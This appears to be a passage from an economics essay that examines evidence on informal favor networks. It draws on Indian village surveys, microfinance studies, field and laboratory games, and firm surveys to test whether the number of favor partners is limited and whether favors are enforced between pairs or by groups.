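Much of the village evidence comes from the Indian state of Karnataka. For *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets* (2024), Banerjee, Breza and colleagues asked adults in 75 villages to name the people with whom they had each of 12 kinds of relationship. Four of the questions were about favors: whom the person borrowed money from, whom they lent it to, and whom they borrowed goods such as kerosene and rice from or lent them to. The rest covered visits, relatives, friends, medical help, advice and prayer. The questionnaire limited how many names people could give.

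Jackson and colleagues used the answers from 2006 to test their theory, which predicts that two people who exchange favors will have a partner in common. About 80 percent of favor links were supported in this way. Clustering, the share of cases in which two partners of the same person are linked to each other, was only 10 to 30 percent.

Social quilts made of triangles would produce both numbers. If Ann belongs to three triangles that share only her, she has six partners and all her links are supported. But only three of the 15 possible pairs among her partners are linked, so her clustering is 20 percent. It would be 33 percent with two triangles and 11 percent with five.

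The strength of the 80 percent figure as evidence depends on which relationships count as support. In 2006, 11.9 percent of household pairs had at least one of the 12 kinds of link. If those links were random in a village of 220 households, about the average size, 95 percent of all pairs would have a contact in common. If only favor links counted and each household had four, about 4 percent of those links would be supported by chance. A common partner who exchanges favors with both households is therefore much stronger evidence than a common acquaintance.

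Even then, relatives and next-door neighbors tend to know the same people whether or not they punish anyone. Bilateral enforcement is also compatible with any amount of support. In Çelebi's main example, a village where everyone has nine partners is stable whether or not those partners know one another. The Karnataka pattern fits group pressure, but it doesn't rule out each pair enforcing its own favors.

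### How surveys make circles look smaller

Çelebi's figure that more than 95 percent of people in Indian villages had fewer than five partners comes from 72 of these villages. It may partly reflect incomplete sampling, because in 2006 the researchers had network answers from only 46 percent of households. They learned about a link if they interviewed either household, which happens with probability 1 − 0.54² = 0.708, so they missed about 29 percent of links.

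Links are missing only between households that were both not interviewed. If a household with nine partners was interviewed, all nine appear in the data. If it wasn't, only the partners who were interviewed appear, about four on average, with a 60 percent chance of fewer than five. So if every household really had nine partners, about 32 percent would appear to have fewer than five, which is a large distortion but far below 95 percent.

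However, Çelebi counts individuals, and the researchers asked only some of the adults the detailed questions. If his count includes people who were never interviewed, it could understate those people's circles by much more.

The number of partners also depends on which relationships are counted. Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy (2016), in *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, ran an experiment in 34 of the Karnataka villages. Their participants had ten connections on average, counting all 12 kinds of relationship together. At the household level, a density of 11.9 percent implies about 26 links per household in a village of average size. A limit on favor partners has to be checked against favor links, since people may pray or socialize with many neighbors who would never lend them money.

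Limits on how many names people can give seem to matter less. *Reciprocated Versus Unreciprocated Sharing in Social Networks* (Schechter and Yuskavage, 2011) covers 449 households in 15 Paraguayan villages. The researchers asked people which households they would turn to for a loan of about $4 if they had a personal problem, and which households would turn to them. People could name as many as they liked. The longest lists had 14 lenders and 32 borrowers, but the median was two for each.

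In many of these relationships, help flows in only one direction. People said that only 49 percent of the households they would ask for a loan would also ask them. One-way help tended to go from richer households to poorer ones. Neither bilateral nor group enforcement explains this pattern, since the richer household expects no loan in return. A count of everyone who might lend a person money can therefore overstate the number of favor partners. But a household can be a partner without having lent anything recently. Schechter and Yuskavage note that transfers in a given year may go only one way even when both sides could call on each other.

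Schechter and Yuskavage also found high levels of support among the two-way links in Paraguay, as Jackson and colleagues had predicted.

### What happened when formal lenders arrived

Between 2007 and 2010, a microfinance company began lending in 43 of the 75 Karnataka villages. It had planned to enter all of them, but a crisis in the industry stopped its expansion. Banerjee and colleagues returned in 2012 and reached 89 percent of households. The chance of a link between two households had fallen by 11 percent in the villages with microfinance relative to those without it (p = 0.077).

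Links declined even between households that were unlikely to borrow, not just among borrowers, who might well need their neighbors less. The researchers identified these households with a statistical model trained to predict who would take a loan if one were available. A link between two unlikely borrowers was 5.8 percentage points less likely to survive than a similar link in a village without microfinance. A triangle of three unlikely borrowers was 7.8 points more likely to lose at least one link.

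The company had chosen which villages to enter first, so something else about those villages might explain the difference. Banerjee and colleagues therefore studied Hyderabad, where another lender had entered 52 of 104 neighborhoods at random and the rest two years later. In 2012, the chance of a link was 22 percent lower in the neighborhoods with early access (p = 0.062), and links between unlikely borrowers had declined by about as much. The network data were less detailed here, so the researchers estimated the links from how many households with certain traits each person knew.

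Bilateral enforcement can explain why borrowers lose partners. Suppose Carol can now get a loan from a company. She needs Alice and Bob less often, so her links with them are worth less to her and she may start refusing their requests. If she does, Alice and Bob, who don't borrow from the company, each have room for a new partner. In Çelebi's model, both would gain by helping each other if they don't already, so links between nonborrowers should hold steady or increase.

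In the model, an opposing effect arises when Alice loses Carol, because she then asks her other partners for help more often, and some of them may no longer find her worth helping. But people who lose partners in this way could still form links with one another, so the effect doesn't explain a lasting decline.

The same evidence is hard to explain by group enforcement. If Carol helped to enforce favors between Alice and Bob, their link might fail once she loses interest. Triangles made up entirely of nonborrowers should then be the safest, but in Karnataka they were the most likely to lose a link.

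Banerjee and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which people keep old relationships and form new ones by spending time at places like the village square or a tea shop. If borrowers have less reason to go, others find fewer people there and go less often too. Friends who don't borrow may then lose touch with each other. In Karnataka, advice links also declined, which suggests that people were losing whole relationships. Households unlikely to borrow from the company also borrowed less from informal sources. In Hyderabad, such households became less able to keep their consumption steady when their income changed.

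The Hyderabad results also suggest that people are slow to replace lost partners. Lending stopped there in 2010, but two years later links were still scarcer in the neighborhoods where it had started early. If people could easily find new partners, the number of links should have recovered by then. Slow replacement would help bilateral enforcement, but the evidence for it is only an inference from the timing, since Banerjee and colleagues did not track how individuals searched for partners.

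### Villagers playing for money

Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested whether people who know each other need outside enforcement. Villagers played a game in pairs. Each round, one player chosen at random received 250 rupees, about two days' wages, and the other received nothing. Before the draw, each said how much they would share if they won. The experimenters carried out this promise in one version of the game, but in the other the winner could give less or nothing. After each round, the game had a one-in-six chance of ending.

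The participants would go on living in the same village, so cheating in the game could damage a relationship outside it. Social distance was the number of links between two people, so friends were at distance one and friends of friends at distance two. Removing outside enforcement made essentially no difference to the closest pairs. For each further step of distance, removing it lowered transfers by another 3.5 percent and raised the variability of consumption by another 6.6 percent, relative to their averages under enforcement.

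Friends might behave well because they don't want to lose each other's help, which would be bilateral enforcement. They might also worry about what their common friends would hear. Chandrasekhar and colleagues don't try to separate these motives. But they compared games with and without enforcement, so they could rule out one simple alternative, that people just give a fixed extra amount to those they like.

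People also shared risk better without enforcement when their partner was central in the village network, meaning that news from that partner would spread widely. A central partner can do more damage to someone's reputation but is also more likely to deal with them again, so this result also can't separate the effect of reputation from that of future dealings.

In another experiment, Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy (*Network Centrality and Informal Institutions*, 2015) had people in 40 Indian villages play trust games, sometimes with a third villager who could punish. Replacing a punisher at the 25th percentile of centrality with one at the 75th raised efficiency by 21 percent. They attribute three-fifths of this effect to enforcement and two-fifths to information. Villagers evidently care what a well-connected third party might do. But the experimenters assigned the role of punisher, so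 the result doesn't show how often neighbors punish on their own.

### Whom firms expect to punish a cheat

*Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam* (McMillan and Woodruff, 1999) studied private firms that sold to customers on credit when no court would enforce the debt. According to Çelebi, only 19 percent of the firms expected third parties to punish a partner who cheated them, which he takes as evidence that firms rely mainly on bilateral enforcement.

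In McMillan and Woodruff's study, firms gave more credit to customers they had found through their business networks, and this advantage lasted. If networks only helped firms choose reliable customers, the advantage should have faded as each firm got to know its customers for itself. McMillan and Woodruff infer that firms also use networks to punish customers who don't pay.

A Newswise press release on the study describes managers who check a customer's finances and character with others, trade information in teahouses and bars, and negotiate patiently when a customer doesn't pay. Some of this gossip may work as punishment, even if few managers think of it that way, because a customer with a bad name will find it harder to get credit elsewhere without any organized boycott.

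McMillan and Woodruff also found that a firm is more willing to offer credit when the customer would have trouble finding another supplier. This fits bilateral enforcement closely, because such a customer has more to lose by not paying.

The evidence from Romania is clearer. Hendley and Murrell (2003), in *Which mechanisms support the fulfillment of sales agreements?*, asked company directors what makes their trading partners keep agreements. Bilateral relationships mattered most, but firms also used the law extensively. Third parties were less important. Çelebi puts the shares at 56 percent for bilateral mechanisms and under 11 percent for third parties, in a study of 254 firms, which leaves about a third for the law and anything else. He also cites later work by Murrell, which found that firms favor bilateral enforcement when they deal with each other often and when quality matters but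 is hard to prove. We would expect the effect of frequent dealing from the pair inequality.

Hendley and Murrell also conclude that the three mechanisms do not complement one another. This fits poorly with Çelebi's second example, in which a weak court helps people sustain bilateral ties.

None of these figures shows whether firms have a limited number of partners, or why. Çelebi cites a literature survey by Malcomson that describes firms building long-term relationships with only some of their suppliers. A partner limit would explain this, but so would the expense of getting to know a supplier.

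### Blat and what came after it

Çelebi relies on a 1998 book by Alena Ledeneva, based on 56 interviews, for evidence about the Soviet favor exchange called blat. Ledeneva writes of "the absence of any sanctions outside the relationship", and one interviewee explained that a person who asked for too much risked a refusal or even the loss of the relationship. This is some of the most direct testimony for bilateral enforcement, though it comes from participants describing blat in general terms.

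It is less clear that blat partners could replace each other. A Soviet lawyer's weekly needs included food, dry cleaning, toilet paper, concert tickets and flowers, and a friend in a grocery could hardly help with all of them. Many of Ledeneva's respondents remembered needing acquaintances in every area of life where there might be shortages. Partners therefore seem to have specialized, with perhaps a few people able to provide each thing. Such specialization can raise the partner limit, as it did in the main example.

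Çelebi writes that most people in the Soviet Union relied on a small set of others. But he also quotes a 2004 study of the Kyrgyz Republic by Kuehnast and Dudwick, which says that Soviet equality let most people build "far-reaching networks". Neither statement includes a number of partners, so we can't compare blat with any particular limit on how many partners a person can have.

Kuehnast and Dudwick report that after the Soviet Union broke up, poor people's social circles shrank and they saw others less often. Better-off people became more reluctant to help poor relatives, and they could use cash to supplement or replace their connections. Ledeneva's interviewees tell similar stories. One said that friends who had become businessmen gradually distanced themselves. Çelebi also cites a report that poor people in Jordan withdrew from social networks after abrupt market reforms.

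Çelebi's model of rich and poor fits the separation between the two groups but fits the size of their circles less well. In his worked example, favors become easier for the rich to do and stay as hard as before for the poor, so nearly all the poor in a large society have two partners both before and after the change. Their circles would shrink if favors became harder for them to do. If the cost of a favor had been 1 for everyone under the Soviet system and had then risen to 1.3 for the poor, their limit would have fallen from four partners to two. This may well be what happened, since poverty makes it harder to lend money or host visitors, but it is not the change in his example.

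The model also implies that the circles of the rich grew, but none of the three findings that Çelebi lists from Kuehnast and Dudwick shows this. If the rich could do without connections, their circles may have shrunk too. Çelebi mentions a model by Barron, Guo and Reich in which richer people lose their reason to exchange favors and leave the community. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to know how many favor partners the newly rich had before and after.

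Çelebi first drafted his paper in 2021, after the work on blat, the Kyrgyz study, the Indian village data and the surveys of firms had been published. His model explains facts he already knew, and he could choose assumptions and examples to match them. The idea of supported links has faced a harder test, because Schechter and Yuskavage looked for such links in data that the idea's inventors had not collected. Banerjee and colleagues also took their hypotheses from Karnataka before they examined the network data from Hyderabad.

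### Networks in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and choose the network. In *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks*, Gallo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested the theory of Jackson and colleagues with 225 students in Singapore. Each student took a place in a small network. The computer called on them in random order, and each could either cut one link and gain 110 points or keep all their links. Play continued until everyone in turn had kept their links or no links were left. Each student then earned 100 points for every link they still had.

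A single link was therefore worth less than the reward for cutting it, so a pair with no other partners should always break up. A student should keep a link only if cutting it would mean losing a second one. This happens in a ring, where cutting one link makes the whole ring fall apart, as in the earlier example of four people.

The students played on networks that should last according to the theory and on networks that should not. At first, the shape of the network had no significant effect on what they did. Students who had kept all the money in an earlier sharing task were more likely to cut links. Then everyone practiced on 11 networks against computer players programmed to choose optimally. After that, the odds that a student would cut a link were 72 percent lower in networks that should last than in the others.

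Social quilts did not do as well as the theory suggests. After practice, the odds of cutting a link were 80 percent lower in single rings of three, four or five people than in networks that the theory predicts will not last. For quilts of two or three triangles joined at one person, the difference was not significant. Gallo and colleagues argue that a ring is easier to understand because one cut destroys all of it, while in a quilt people have to work out which links will survive.

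The experiment shows that people can respond to the threat of losing several partners if they can see how the losses would follow. It can't show whether they would rely on bilateral enforcement where that is enough, because it is never enough with the experiment's payoffs. But if the difficulty of foreseeing losses matters this much, bilateral enforcement has an advantage that the models leave out, since Tom needs to think only about what Ruth will do.

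In *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) let people choose their partners. They had 384 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of 12. Everyone started out linked to everyone else in their group. In each round, some pairs could drop their link or form a new one, and then each person either cooperated with all their partners or defected against all of them.

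The researchers varied whether 9 percent or 50 percent of pairs could change their link in each round. In half of the groups, there was also a 15 percent chance that the computer would reverse a person's choice, so others couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate. The table gives the share of all possible pairs who were linked and both meant to cooperate, and the number of such partners this implies for each person.

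| | No reversed choices | 15% of choices reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of pairs can change | 25.5% (2.8 partners) | 14.4% (1.6 partners) |
| 50% of pairs can change | 28.5% (3.1 partners) | 19.8% (2.2 partners) |

Reversed choices lowered cooperation significantly at both speeds. When half of the pairs could change, people were less likely to drop a partner with a poor record, who might have been unlucky, and more likely to offer such a person a new link. Cooperators so had more trouble finding one another and keeping defectors out. The speed of change had no significant effect at the 5 percent level. In the experiment with private costs, Degan and colleagues likewise found that many people failed to cooperate when they couldn't tell why a partner had refused.

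Enforcement was not purely bilateral here, because everyone could see what the others had done in the last five rounds and could drop or avoid someone for cheating somebody else. Participants also couldn't defect against one partner while cooperating with the rest.

People in this game had only about three cooperating partners out of a possible 11. The gains from different partners add up, so a tenth cooperating partner is worth as much as the first. Small circles can therefore arise even when partners aren't substitutes for each other, which makes the small circles in the village data weaker evidence for Çelebi's explanation.

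A direct test of Çelebi's theory would compare two versions of a favor game. In the first, any partner could meet a person's need, so a second helper on the same day would add nothing. In the second, each partner would meet a different need. If a link were worth the same in both versions to someone with a single partner, the theory would predict a limit on the number of partners only in the first version.

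### Other reasons for small circles

Keeping up a relationship takes effort even when nobody needs a favor. This seems an obvious reason to have few partners, but by itself it doesn't produce a limit. Suppose each link costs both people k per period and favors are fixed-rate. With no outside penalty, a link then lasts if

c ≤ δ(r(v − c) − k)/(1 − δ).

The number of partners doesn't appear in the test, so either every link passes or every link fails. In the earlier example of a pair, with v = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.95 and r = 0.0375, a link is worth 1.425 without upkeep. With upkeep of k = 0.01, it is worth 1.235, which is more than c, so people could keep any number of partners. With k = 0.03, it is worth 0.855, which is less than c, so they could keep none.

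Upkeep limits the number of partners if each further link takes more effort than the last. Time works this way, since someone who already spends most evenings with friends has to give up something more important to see another. Upkeep also matters more when favors are substitutable, because the last few links are worth little. In the main example, an upkeep of 0.01 per period, equivalent to doing one extra favor every two years if a period is a week, lowers the limit from nine partners to seven. An upkeep of 0.1 lowers it to three. Substitutable favors and modest upkeep together could therefore explain a count below five in Indian villages.

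The two explanations make opposite predictions about what happens when an employer shortens everyone's shifts. If people have few partners because they lack time, they should now keep more. If they have few because partners can stand in for each other, the limit on partners falls once people are free often enough, so they should keep fewer. Researchers could look for this difference where an employer changes only some workers' schedules.

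The evidence from the microfinance studies favors time and chance meetings as the explanation for why circles shrank, because advice links declined along with financial ones and people who didn't borrow lost links to one another. But something else may have kept the circles small to begin with.

Investment in a particular partner is another possible explanation. A buyer may have to train a supplier or adapt its equipment, and that spending is wasted if they stop trading. Çelebi compares his result with a 2011 model by Board, in which a firm facing this problem divides its possible partners into insiders, with whom it deals regularly, and outsiders. He also cites earlier work by Asanuma on such investments. For firms, this explanation is at least as plausible as substitutability. It seems weaker for the villages, since lending someone $4 or some kerosene takes little preparation, yet people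 in Paraguay named a median of only two lenders.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing goods. If investment keeps circles small, a firm should have few long-term suppliers for custom-made parts and many for standard ones. If suppliers are hard to keep because they can replace each other, the limit should appear for standard parts instead. The comparison should cover only suppliers the firm has to trust without a contract, because a firm can buy standard goods from any number of strangers if it can check the quality and pay on delivery.

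Some of the doubts about measurement could be addressed without a new survey. Both waves of the Karnataka data are public, and the 2012 wave captures 98.8 percent of household links. Using the 2012 wave to count favor partners in the 32 villages that microfinance had not reached would show how much the earlier figure depended on missing interviews.

It is harder to find out who punishes a refusal, because a list of partners doesn't record refusals. Researchers would need a history of requests that shows who asked whom, who was free, who said no, and whom each of them helped afterward. A workplace might keep such a record when people swap shifts. If Tom refuses Ruth and only she stops covering for him, enforcement is bilateral. If Carol stops too, researchers would need to know whether she stopped because she heard about the refusal or because she found someone else to swap with.
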